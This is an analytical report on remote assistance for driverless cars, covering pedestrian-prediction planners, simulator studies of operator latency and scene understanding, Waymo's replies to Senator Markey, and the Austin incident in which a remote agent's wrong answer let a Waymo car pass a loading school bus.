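*A Motion for No Motion* (Schippers, Schrank and colleagues, 2025) describes the remote tests more fully. Twenty people, with an average age of 25, drove the car around a 50-by-20-metre area. Each drove from inside the car, from a remote station with a moving seat platform, and from the same station with the platform off. A safety driver stayed in the car. Remote driving was limited to 11 km/h, and the researchers asked participants to keep to that limit inside the car as well.

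The station used a 5G connection with an estimated round-trip latency of 100 to 400 milliseconds. At 11 km/h, the car travels 0.3 to 1.2 metres in that time. The Delft planner would make up to four new plans in the same period, which is another reason to leave an ordinary pedestrian's small changes of pace to the ADS.

Participants followed a lane, passed some fences, stopped at a line and drove over bumps. They kept to the lane about as well from the remote station as from inside the car, but they stopped further short of the line and passed the fences at a greater distance. Stopping early and leaving extra room would be harmless near a pedestrian, but Schippers and colleagues attribute the early stops to poorer perception of distance, which could also make a driver stop too late. Participants rated their workload at least 70% higher when driving remotely. The moving platform helped them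 sense the road surface but did not improve their driving.

The paper reports that people drove faster remotely in its results section, but slower in its discussion. The discussion is probably right, because it uses the lower speed to explain several other results, and participants inside the car could physically exceed the limit.

These tests covered both modes but not what would trigger a switch between them. In the remote tests, a safety driver gave control to a participant who had already practised and knew what to do next. The ADS never prompted a handover by detecting an unfamiliar scene. De Groot and colleagues leave a self-assessment method for switching modes to future work, so they could not test a complete policy for requesting help.

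The project held a live demonstration of the Delft car interacting with vulnerable road users on February 25, 2026, according to *Automated Mobility* (2026), an announcement by ICCS, the Greek institute that coordinated the project. The announcement gives no test results.

### Using the car's own motion to find out

The Delft planner mostly waits for a pedestrian's movement to become clearer. A car can also move in a way that prompts the pedestrian to show what she intends. Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues at Texas A&M University tried this in their 2020 paper, *A POMDP Treatment of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*. The hidden variables in their POMDP were who the pedestrian thought should go first and whether she was cautious or reckless.

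The planner receives a large penalty if the car and the pedestrian are on the crossing together, and a reward for keeping up the car's speed. It receives no reward just for learning about the pedestrian.

In the model, the pedestrian's intention depends on the time gap the car leaves her. If she means to go first and the gap is small, she has a 14% chance of keeping that intention at the next step if she is cautious and a 30% chance if she is reckless. With a large gap, the chances are 74% and 90%. The car can therefore change her intention, as well as discover it, by slowing down or keeping its speed. Hsu and colleagues chose these numbers themselves and suggest that experiments could improve them.

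In simulation, the car often kept a fairly high speed as it approached a pedestrian. A cautious pedestrian slowed down and let it pass, while a reckless one sped up, and the car adjusted. Human drivers in an earlier study instead slowed first and then watched how the pedestrian responded.

The researchers also let the simulated car flash its headlights to signal that the pedestrian could go first. The car did this often, despite a penalty, and settled the crossing order sooner. But the simulated pedestrian always understood the signal.

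The track trial used a self-driving Lincoln MKZ and a manikin on a remote-controlled car. A camera on a lamp post located the manikin. The Lincoln slowed to 3 m/s (about 11 km/h) as it approached the crossing, and the planner took over once the car was within 14 metres of it. At that speed, the car would cover the 14 metres in 4.7 seconds, so a remote answer that took five seconds would have come too late unless the car slowed further.

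The team ran 46 trials but reports only illustrative ones, with no overall collision rate or crossing times. In one, the car slowed, let a "reckless" manikin cross, and sped up again. In another, it began to slow for a "cautious" manikin, detected that it was stopping, and drove past. Both times the car slowed first, as the human drivers had, so these examples don't show the bolder approach from the simulation.

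The people steering the manikin had also decided from the start whether to cross before or after the car. They were in no danger, so they had little reason to change their minds as the car approached. The trial shows that the planner, running on a real car, could interpret the manikin's movement, but not that the car's motion could influence a pedestrian.

Two years earlier, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2018) had tested a robot scooter among real people on a busy campus plaza in Singapore. In *PORCA*, they report that the scooter, driving at up to 1 m/s, avoided everyone in all trials, but they don't say how many trials they ran. Their simulations show why a vehicle might need to move first. When a crowd stood still, a simple controller that kept its distance never reached its goal in 300 runs. The new planner edged forward until people made way, and it reached the goal every time without a collision.

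The simulated crowd followed the same model that the planner used to predict it. At very close range, that model gives the pedestrian up to 95% of the responsibility for avoiding a collision. This may be realistic for a scooter at walking pace, but a robotaxi company could not reasonably assume that pedestrians will get out of the car's way.

### What changes at street speed

The Delft simulations ran at about 6 km/h. At that speed, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 0.3 seconds and 22 centimetres. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves less than 40 centimetres in that time, so even a crude prediction is good enough. At 40 km/h, the car takes 1.9 seconds to stop, and the pedestrian can walk 2.6 metres, enough to get from the kerb into its path.

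A planner with the same collision limit would then have to slow down for many people who are only standing near the road. If its designers relaxed the limit to keep traffic moving, they would accept more risk to those people. The Delft results support leaving ordinary pedestrians to the ADS when the car is moving near walking pace, but they don't show that the ADS can handle them without help on a faster street.

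The remote tests have the same limitation. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) took part in them, and its *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025) notes that the value of motion feedback at higher speeds still needs research. Germany has had rules for remote driving on public roads since December 1, 2025. With a round-trip latency of 400 milliseconds, a car at 40 km/h travels 4.4 metres before a remote driver can see the effect of her command on her screen.

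A robotaxi on a faster street could slow to about 10 km/h whenever it is unsure about someone ahead. Driving 30 metres at that speed instead of 40 km/h adds about eight seconds, plus a little for braking and speeding up again. That delay is minor for one hesitant pedestrian, but it adds up on a street where people stand at every kerb. To save any of that time, a remote operator would have to answer reliably in well under eight seconds.

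## How quickly a remote operator understands a scene

How quickly a remote operator understands the scene mainly determines whether she can answer in under eight seconds, because the network usually adds well under a second of delay. The supporting experiments tested operators, mostly in simulators, and did not test how a car would use their answers.

### From the alert to the answer

When the ADS asks about the woman at the kerb, the operator has to notice the alert, connect to the car and work out where it is, which way it faces and whether it is moving. The operator then has to find the right woman on the screen, watch her long enough to judge her movement, and reply. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that operators receive, check and confirm the notification before they connect to the vehicle, so some of the answer time may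 pass before they see any video.

Psychologists call the operator's understanding of the scene "situation awareness." The usual definition, by Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) applies these levels to remote operators. At the crossing, the operator perceives a woman by the road, understands that she is close to the car's path and looking at her phone, and predicts that she will stay there. In Endsley's model each level depends on the one before, so an operator who is wrong about which way the car is facing may make a sensible prediction about the wrong person.

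Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross requires all three levels of situation awareness, while recognizing a bag on the road requires little more than the first. An operator who identifies a bag in two seconds may therefore take much longer to judge what a pedestrian will do.

Video also makes the first level harder. The same workplace study cites research from 2001 in which people watching remote video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects. A driver inside the car has felt it brake and seen the previous street, while a remote operator usually joins without knowing what has just happened.

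### How long understanding takes

People can get the gist of a picture in a fraction of a second, but they need longer to understand traffic. Lu and colleagues (2017) showed people video clips of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the layout of the cars. Participants needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and at least 20 seconds to judge the cars' relative speeds.

Drivers who take over a partly automated car from inside respond sooner than remote operators. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured about 3 seconds on the road, and Mok and colleagues (2017) found that people who had been playing on a tablet needed 5 to 8 seconds. But those drivers were already at the scene, and taking the wheel doesn't prove they understood it.

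Neither kind of experiment quite matches a question about one pedestrian. Lu's participants had to remember several vehicles, which is more than the operator has to do, but they didn't have to answer an alert or connect to a car. If seven seconds is roughly right, a car travelling at 40 km/h would have to request help 88 metres from the woman to have room to stop.

How quickly an operator understands a scene can depend on whether the car's request gives a reason. In field trials of semi-autonomous ground vehicles, Scholtz and colleagues (2004) found that operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, but 162 seconds on average when it asked for help without giving a cause. Those vehicles were crossing rough ground more than twenty years ago, so the times are a poor guide to how long a remote robotaxi operator would take. The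 difference between them is more useful, because a modern operator who doesn't know why the car has stopped still has to search the whole scene for the reason.

The tablet interface in *Guiding, not Driving* is designed to avoid that search. It assumes that the car can usually identify why it needs help, and offers commands that fit the reason. A status bar shows road signs and notices from earlier in the trip, because the operator wasn't there to see them. Fourteen experienced remote operators tried the interface in three situations: a police roadblock, a merge into heavy traffic, and a fixed obstacle.

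The researchers built the prototype from 175 screens, animated with screenshots from short simulations, to assess its usability and acceptance. This method is reasonable for testing whether operators understand a menu, but poor for timing their judgement of a pedestrian, because that judgement depends on small movements.

The assumption that the ADS can identify its own problem is also weakest when its perception is badly wrong. In Tempe, the software would have reported the woman to a remote operator as a vehicle or a bicycle. A wrong label might delay an operator more than no label, because the operator would begin by looking for the wrong thing. The request should mark the location that triggered it and include the last few seconds of video, so that the operator can see how the pedestrian got there.

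In a choice-reaction task using 360-degree driving videos, people responded faster and more accurately with a headset than with a screen (Mutzenich, 2022, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*). But a headset may be less comfortable over a whole shift, and if an operator takes ten seconds to put it on, the delay will cancel out the time it saves.

### The 300-millisecond study

Discussions of remote operation often focus on latency, and many cite a 2019 simulator study by Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) reprints it in full. Twenty-eight people (average age 27) drove remotely for the first time, using a steering wheel, pedals and three 32-inch monitors. After up to 200 seconds of practice, they drove a slalom between pylons, followed a winding road and parked between cars, doing each task with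 three different delays.

| Median result | No added delay | 150 ms each way | 300 ms each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip, including the simulator's own delay | 66 ms | 366 ms | 666 ms |
| Slalom speed (km/h) | 20.1 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| Share of slalom time outside the lane | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Winding-road speed (km/h) | 38.3 | 34.6 | 31.4 |
| Parking speed (km/h) | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall workload score | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |

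In the slalom, people drove significantly slower even with the smaller delay, and they left the lane significantly more often with the larger one. On the winding road, only the larger delay reduced their speed significantly. Neither delay had a significant effect on parking.

The researchers recommend keeping the round-trip delay below 300 ms, but the condition that clearly harmed lane keeping had a delay of 300 ms in each direction, or 600 ms in total. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises the delays as 0, 150 and 300 ms without mentioning that they applied both ways, so a reader would think the harmful delay was half as long as it was.

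The study doesn't establish a fixed limit on delay, even for remote driving. The drivers were beginners on roads with no other traffic, and the researchers conclude that the acceptable delay depends on the task.

It is still less suited to setting a limit for remote assistance, where latency delays a single reply instead of every turn of the wheel. The operator's answer time is

$$t_{\text{answer}} = q + n + u + r + 2\ell$$

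where *q* is the wait for a free operator, *n* the time to notice the request and connect, *u* the time to understand the scene, *r* the time to enter a reply, and *ℓ* the latency in each direction. With a latency of 300 ms, the last term is 0.6 seconds. If understanding the scene takes seven seconds, removing the latency altogether would shorten the answer time by less than a tenth. A company that publishes only its latency has left out most of what determines when an answer arrives.

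Latency can still make an answer wrong. By the time a reply reaches the car, the newest image the operator could have used is at least 0.6 seconds old. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 84 centimetres in that time, enough to step off the kerb, so the car has to discard answers about someone who has since moved.

Poor video may be a bigger problem for a factual question. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) in which remote operators took significantly longer to react when the video was heavily compressed. Neumeier had people rate driving clips at different levels of compression, but the ratings did not yield an acceptable minimum quality for a suburban street on a rainy night or for a highway in rain at dawn or dusk. Pedestrians are hard to see in such conditions, so the ADS may be more likely to need help with them.

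One of Neumeier's methods for saving bandwidth keeps only the lane sharp and blurs the rest of the picture. That may be good enough for steering, but it would blur a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. Another version also keeps detected objects sharp, which helps the operator see the pedestrian only if the software has detected them.

### Driving past simulated pedestrians

Unlike the 2019 study, the simulator study by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues included pedestrians. Twenty-five people, with an average age of 27.5, watched views from the car's left, front and right cameras on three 55-inch screens. In each of five drives, they dealt with staged problems, including people getting off a bus, unexpected crossings, a rolling box and a broken traffic signal.

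The researchers varied the video quality and added up to 300 ms of delay to the system's existing round-trip delay of about 413 ms. Participants changed steering direction significantly more often with the longer delay, but their speed did not fall significantly.

The crash results are too imprecise to show whether a longer delay increased crashes. With 100 ms of added delay and the poorest video, participants crashed about 0.28 times per drive. The estimated crash rate with 300 ms was 2.3 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 7.6 times. The paper combines crashes of all kinds, so the figures don't show how often participants hit the pedestrians.

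Trautmannsheimer and colleagues suggest monitoring operators' heartbeats to detect overload before they make mistakes, but their own heart data need checking first. The results table shows both heart rate and the interval between beats increasing with latency. Since a faster heart has shorter intervals, at least one of those results is probably wrong.

The study also did not measure how long someone takes to understand a scene they have just joined. The participants were already driving when each problem appeared, so they knew where the car was and what it had been doing. A remote operator who answers a request has to find this out first.

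### A short question compared with a full drive

| | "Will she cross?" | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator must understand | What one person will do in the next few seconds | The road around the car and how the car responds to the controls |
| Effect of latency | Lengthens the answer once and makes it slightly out of date | Delays every correction |
| How the session ends | The operator replies | The operator guides the car to a safe state and hands control back |
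| Who watches for other hazards | The ADS | The operator, with help from the ADS if the design provides it |

A remote driver has to return control to the ADS afterwards, which isn't necessary when the operator only answers a short question. One expert consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* stressed that the car must notify her when it can drive itself again.

But an operator who is asked a narrow question may concentrate on the marked woman, correctly answer that she will stay, and miss a child coming up behind her. The ADS must treat the reply as information about the woman only, and keep monitoring everyone else. If it treats "not crossing" as permission to go, the operator needs to check the whole scene, which uses up much of the time the narrow question saved.

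The operator could also ask the woman what she intends. *You, Me, and the AV*, by Tener, Lanir and Boker, proposes letting remote operators communicate with people on the street through a voice link, a video of the operator on the windscreen, or typed messages on the car's body, but it reports no experiment. A conversation would probably take longer than a judgement from video, so it makes sense mainly when the car has stopped and neither party wants to go first. It could remove much of the guesswork if the woman hears the question and does what she says she will.

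### Why working operators may differ

People in these experiments knew that something was about to happen. Neumeier's participants received instructions before each drive, and a display showed them roughly how much latency to expect. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues placed the staged problems close together, so their participants had little time to lose concentration. An operator may take longer to notice a request after waiting twenty minutes for it, or may reply out of habit after just having answered thirty others.

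The participants also couldn't hurt anyone, and Neumeier and colleagues acknowledge that people would probably drive differently if someone could get hurt. Real danger might make operators look more carefully, so they would answer more slowly but make fewer errors. It might also make them say "she will cross" whenever they have any doubt. Few crossings would then go wrong, but asking would save the cars little time.

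The sessions were much shorter than a normal working day. The first participant in the 2026 study took two and a half to three hours to complete ten drives, which the researchers considered too long, so they cut the number to five. This was sensible for a laboratory, but the results don't show how operators perform late in a shift, such as in the seventh hour.

The rate of requests is also artificial. In *Introducing ROADS*, 23 people handled up to four requests at once from cars at road works. Experimenters can choose this number to make differences between interfaces visible, but a real operator may get no requests for an hour and then several in quick succession. The mix of cases matters too. In the Nagoya experiment, half of the pedestrians whose intentions were unclear wanted to cross, which may be a far higher share than a working operator would see.

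Working operators have some advantages over the laboratory participants. They have training, may recognise familiar junctions, and may have more camera views than the three in the 2026 study, as well as access to the car's other sensors. The participants in both latency studies were beginners at remote driving or had only a short introduction to the simulator, so experienced operators might cope better with delay. However, the 2026 study ran its video link on a single computer with a steady delay, whereas a mobile connection can slow down or fail.

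Some of these differences make operators answer faster in a simulator than at work, and others make them answer more slowly, so no single correction can convert simulator times into working times. Simulators are more reliable for comparing two displays under the same conditions than for predicting how many seconds an operator will need at work.

### What operating companies should record

For every request about a pedestrian, a company should record when the car sent it, when it appeared at a desk, when the operator opened it, when the first usable picture arrived, when the operator replied and when the car received the reply. These times, with network latency recorded separately in each direction, would show whether a slow answer came from the network, the queue or the operator. The company should report the slowest 1% and 5% of answers as well as the average, because a car approaching a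 kerb has to allow for slow answers.

The record also needs the operator's answer, any later change to it, and what the pedestrian did. A miss is easy to identify, because the operator says "not crossing" and the pedestrian then steps out. False alarms are harder to identify, because the car waits when the operator says "crossing", and the pedestrian may then cross only because it waited.

Measuring rare misses takes a lot of data. Even if operators recognised all of 300 pedestrians who were about to cross, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 such cases without a miss. Only requests about pedestrians who cross count towards that number, so if one pedestrian in fifty crosses, the company would need about 150,000 requests.

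A company could collect this evidence faster by mixing recordings of scenes whose outcome it knows into the ordinary queue. It would stop each video at the moment of the request and ask the operator what the pedestrian will do. Operators should know that such tests occur, but not which requests are tests. The tests should cover different hours of the shift, busy and quiet periods, and scenes in rain and darkness. If a real request arrives during a test, the software should stop the recording at once and connect the operator to the waiting car.

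## Waymo's remote assistance and the Austin school-bus error

Waymo logs every exchange between its cars and its remote operators, whom it calls agents, and scores them on correctness and speed. Most of what outsiders know about these exchanges comes from Waymo. In February and March 2026, Waymo and six competitors answered US Senator Edward Markey's questions about remote assistance. The published file of replies begins with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), about Aurora's driverless trucks. Waymo's reply, signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, is the longest.

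Federal investigators have independently reconstructed one Waymo car's request for remote help. In Austin, Texas, the car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus's signals were active. The agent answered incorrectly, and the car drove past while children were boarding. The investigators' account covers both the car and the agent, which is rare in this field, although the request concerned a bus rather than a pedestrian.

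### From the car's question to its next move

According to McNamara, the ADS contacts remote agents when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed without help. Agents do not watch the cars for signs of trouble. Software sends each request to an available agent certified for that type of task. The simplest tasks include checking whether the cabin is empty or clean, and the harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. A senior group, the Event Response Team, handles collisions and talks to the police.

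McNamara does not describe the agent's screen, but other companies describe what their operators see. Zoox's operators can see and hear what the ADS does and can see its planned next action. Motional's operators see the exterior sensor and camera views and the car's proposed plan.

A Waymo agent replies with information or a suggested path, on average in "a matter of seconds", including latency. Meanwhile, the ADS keeps driving or keeps the car stopped, and it usually resolves the question before the agent answers. This would often happen with a hesitant pedestrian, who may cross or walk away before the agent has understood the scene.

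If an answer arrives, the ADS can use or reject it. In one of Waymo's video examples, an agent suggests a route, but the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to enter the same space. The car can make this check because its sensors detect the cyclist. McNamara writes that Waymo designed the ADS to refuse unsafe path suggestions and tests this in every software release. He makes no equally specific claim about wrong answers to factual questions.

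### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. The Event Response Team works only in the United States.

These figures put an upper limit on how much help the cars can be getting. Seventy people working around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of attention a week, or at most 106 seconds for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly paid trips. If agents were busy half the time and each request took 15 seconds (both invented figures), they could handle three or four requests per trip, but they might also be idle for most of the day. Seventy people would be enough to answer an occasional question or several on every trip, so McNamara's point that agents make up a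 small part of Waymo's support staff doesn't show how often the cars ask for help.

McNamara gives a median latency of about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. Sending an image to the Philippines and getting a reply therefore takes about 0.2 seconds longer than it would with an American centre, which is much less than the time an agent needs to study the scene. He gives no exact figure for the total response time.

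McNamara's account of what happens after a collision is more worrying. An alert should reach an agent in about a tenth of a second, but the ADS "is designed to pull over with or without this confirmation". If taken literally, this means a Waymo car would repeat the Cruise car's mistake in San Francisco. The Waymo car in Santa Monica stayed in its lane until an agent directed it to the kerb, so the software may have a separate rule for pedestrians, though McNamara does not mention one.

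He says that Waymo has never used remote driving. But the company has built a tool close to it for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road. A member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. At that speed, the car takes about 17 seconds to travel 15 metres.

As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. It has less need for the tool now because it has suspended its commercial freeway rides in every city that had them. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo did this after California barred its driverless cars from freeways on November 11. Three of the cars had driven into a construction zone, and another had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles.

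### The wrong answer in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the main account of the Austin incident and relies on video evidence. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended on the driver's side. The road had no central divider, and Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop.

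An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle drove past on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No".

The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and none crashed.

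Waymo can fairly point out that five of the six vehicles were not its own. But its cars run the same software and share a pool of remote agents, so a flaw in how they ask questions or use the answers could recur across the fleet.

Because the question combined two facts, "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. The car could have asked separately whether the lights were flashing and whether the stop arms were out. If an agent then got one answer wrong, the other might have revealed the mistake.

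The NTSB does not report what the agent saw, how long the answer took or why it was wrong. One guess is that passing vehicles briefly hid the stop arms from the car's cameras. Another is that the agent saw four drivers pass the bus and assumed they were allowed to.

The question should have been easier to answer than whether a pedestrian will cross, because the agent did not have to predict anything. The mistake shows that a remote agent can get even a seemingly easy factual question wrong, but one mistake does not establish an error rate.

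The car also had little to gain by asking. It had already stopped, as the law required, and the correct answer would have kept it there. Once the bus retracted its stop arms and drove away, the car could have continued without an agent's help. A request makes more sense when a bus has been stopped for several minutes, perhaps because it has broken down or a stop arm has jammed.

### Why a safety check can miss a wrong fact

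A collision check compares the car's planned path with the objects around it. The path past the bus was apparently clear, and several vehicles had just driven past without hitting anyone. But passing was illegal because the bus's signals were active, and the agent had just said they were not. If the ADS accepts that answer, a rule to wait while the signals are active no longer applies.

The NTSB has not explained how the software used the answer. The incident still shows why McNamara's assurance about unsafe paths is too narrow. The car can check a suggested path against its sensor readings at the moment it moves. But it asks a factual question when its own reading may be unreliable, so it may have nothing dependable to check the answer against.

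The companies made broader promises in their replies to Markey. Zoox told him that its robotaxi would not follow guidance that conflicted with reality. Zoox can keep that promise only when the car's software interprets reality correctly.

An earlier Waymo recall shows how avoiding a collision differs from obeying the law. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo states that the sensors for detecting vulnerable road users stayed fully functional while its cars drove past stopped school buses. But a bus can block the sensors' view of a child who is about to walk out from in front of it. The law requires drivers to wait because they may not see the child in time, and a car's sensors may not detect the child in time either.

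The ADS could treat the answer as evidence instead of replacing its own estimate with it. Let *p* be the ADS's initial probability that this is a school bus with active signals, and *e* the chance that an agent answers wrongly, whether the correct answer is yes or no. After a "no", the probability becomes

$$p' = \frac{pe}{pe + (1-p)(1-e)}$$

Suppose agents answer wrongly 2% of the time. If the ADS initially assigned a 90% probability to the signals being active, that probability should fall to about 16% after an agent answers "no". If it initially assigned 99%, the probability should fall only to about 67%, so that answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

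If the designers wanted the car to move only when *p′* was below 1%, the car's initial estimate would have to be below about 33%. If two independent agents each answered "no", the initial estimate could be as high as 96%. Real agents would not be fully independent, because both would see the same pictures and might make the same mistake. A second agent would still catch slips such as pressing the wrong button.

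NTSB does not give the car's initial estimate of whether the bus's signals were active. But the car had stopped, so the ADS presumably assigned a substantial probability to active signals. It could have kept checking for flashing lights and stop arms after the remote assistant replied, and waited if it still detected them. The car would then sometimes wait needlessly because its perception was wrong, which is the problem remote assistance is meant to solve, but a needless wait behind a stopped school bus is a minor drawback.

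When a remote agent wrongly tells the car it is safe to pass a pedestrian, the car can still detect her if she steps into the road. But if the car passes a school bus illegally and no child appears, its collision check may never detect the mistake.

### School-bus violations before and after the software fix

The Austin incident came less than two months after Waymo finished updating its cars to keep them from passing stopped school buses. NHTSA had opened an inquiry in October 2025. Its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, cites a media report about a car in Atlanta on September 22.

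Waymo found a fault in software that it had widely deployed from mid-September. A car would stop or slow down for a school bus, then move off while the bus was still loading or unloading, because the automated driving system calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. A change in how the software predicted other road users' behaviour had caused these mistakes. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, and it finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on November 17.

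The update prioritizes waiting for a school bus with active signals over getting out of another vehicle's way, but it still depends on the ADS having correct information about the signals. It could therefore have worked as intended and still failed to prevent the January incident, in which a person gave the ADS incorrect information.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the update. Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more.

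Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is also investigating a car that passed an Austin bus on March 25. Reuters does not report how many of the violations followed a wrong answer from an agent. Without that number, it is hard to know whether Waymo most needs to fix its driving software, its agents' performance or the way the ADS uses their answers.

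The NTSB's findings on the January incident, released on March 3, 2026, are preliminary and give no probable cause. Shortly after the investigation opened, Koopman predicted in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between early 2027 and early 2028.

### How other companies use remote operators

Most of the latency figures in the table come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. It supplements the published letters with follow-up answers from the companies.

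| Company | What remote operators may do | Location | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
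| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, move the car a short distance, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | United States | Worst case 333 ms |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that says its operators may take direct control. They may do so only after other options have failed, to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. In its letter, Tesla allows a takeover at 2 mph or less in one passage but requires the car to be stationary in another. It lists limits on speed and acceleration, but does not say whether the ADS would still brake for a pedestrian during remote driving.

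Aurora's design does not let remote operators steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody answers a request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. The design protects the truck from a remote driver's mistakes and from a lost connection. It would not necessarily have prevented the Austin error, because the remote agent there only answered a question.

Aurora's operators work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. May Mobility's schedule seems better suited to questions that need careful attention, but neither company gives error rates by hour of the shift.

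### The figure every company withheld

Markey asked how often the vehicles request help and how often the answer changes the vehicle's plan. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that the public and regulators need the intervention rates to judge the risks. The office is especially critical of Tesla because its operators may drive the cars.

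The companies gave several reasons for refusing to disclose how often their vehicles request help. McNamara writes that the figures would reveal Waymo's engineering progress to competitors, and that people can learn little about the ADS from the raw number of requests because it resolves most of them before an agent answers. May Mobility argues that the industry has no standard way to count requests, so comparing companies could mislead people. Tesla cites trade secrets, and Nuro adds security and privacy. Aurora says only that the frequency varies.

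May Mobility has a point, because a company that asks for help early may receive many answers it doesn't need, while another may ask rarely because its software is overconfident. A low number of requests could therefore be a bad sign. This is a reason to agree on definitions, not to publish nothing. Waymo's objection to the raw number also doesn't apply to Markey's question about how often an answer changes the car's plan.

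Motional gave more information than most. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around them, but it doesn't show whether the cars ask for help less often overall, because other kinds of request may have increased.

Error rates would be more useful than request rates for deciding whether a car should trust an agent. Markey also asked for every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said there had been none. Five weeks after the wrong answer in Austin, Waymo refused the request, citing confidentiality.

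In its strongest criticism, Markey's office uses the Austin incident to question the companies' claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the agent lacked a US driver's licence or had outdated information because of high latency, but neither explanation is likely. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff in the Philippines. The stop arms were still out when the car passed the bus, so the agent would have seen an active school bus even over a much slower connection.

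The office makes a better case against relying on overseas agents for questions about local traffic law. Waymo trains them in local road rules, but someone who has driven in the United States has probably encountered many more American school buses. Still, the agent who got the Austin question wrong was in the United States, so moving all the agents there would not be enough to prevent such errors.

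### What the law requires

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles, each of which must have a "technical supervisor". The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must be able to deactivate it and approve certain manoeuvres. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a minimal risk condition, suggest a manoeuvre and provide the data the supervisor needs to judge it. The supervisor may approve it only if the data are sufficient and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic.

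The German law also requires the vehicle to check the supervisor's instructions and refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people. A collision check meant to meet that requirement could also miss the Austin error, because the software did not detect anyone in danger. But the law separately requires the vehicle to obey traffic rules by itself, so a manufacturer would struggle to blame an illegal pass entirely on the supervisor's answer.

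California regulates remote assistance mainly through permits and training. In its reply to Markey, Zoox says its operators meet the training requirements in section 227.38(f) of the Department of Motor Vehicles' rules. Nuro says the department reviews its California-based operators and adds them to the company's permits.

Since July 2026, another California law, Assembly Bill 1777, has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The department can also restrict a company's permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. That restriction remains until Waymo shows it has corrected the problems. These powers cover the car's actions whether the ADS or an agent made the mistake, but they don't apply to cars in Texas.

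Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Two later federal initiatives focus on other problems. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July to keep driverless vehicles from obstructing emergency crews. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is working on safety requirements for how the vehicles behave on the road. The bill will be binding only if it becomes law, and the safety requirements are still in development.

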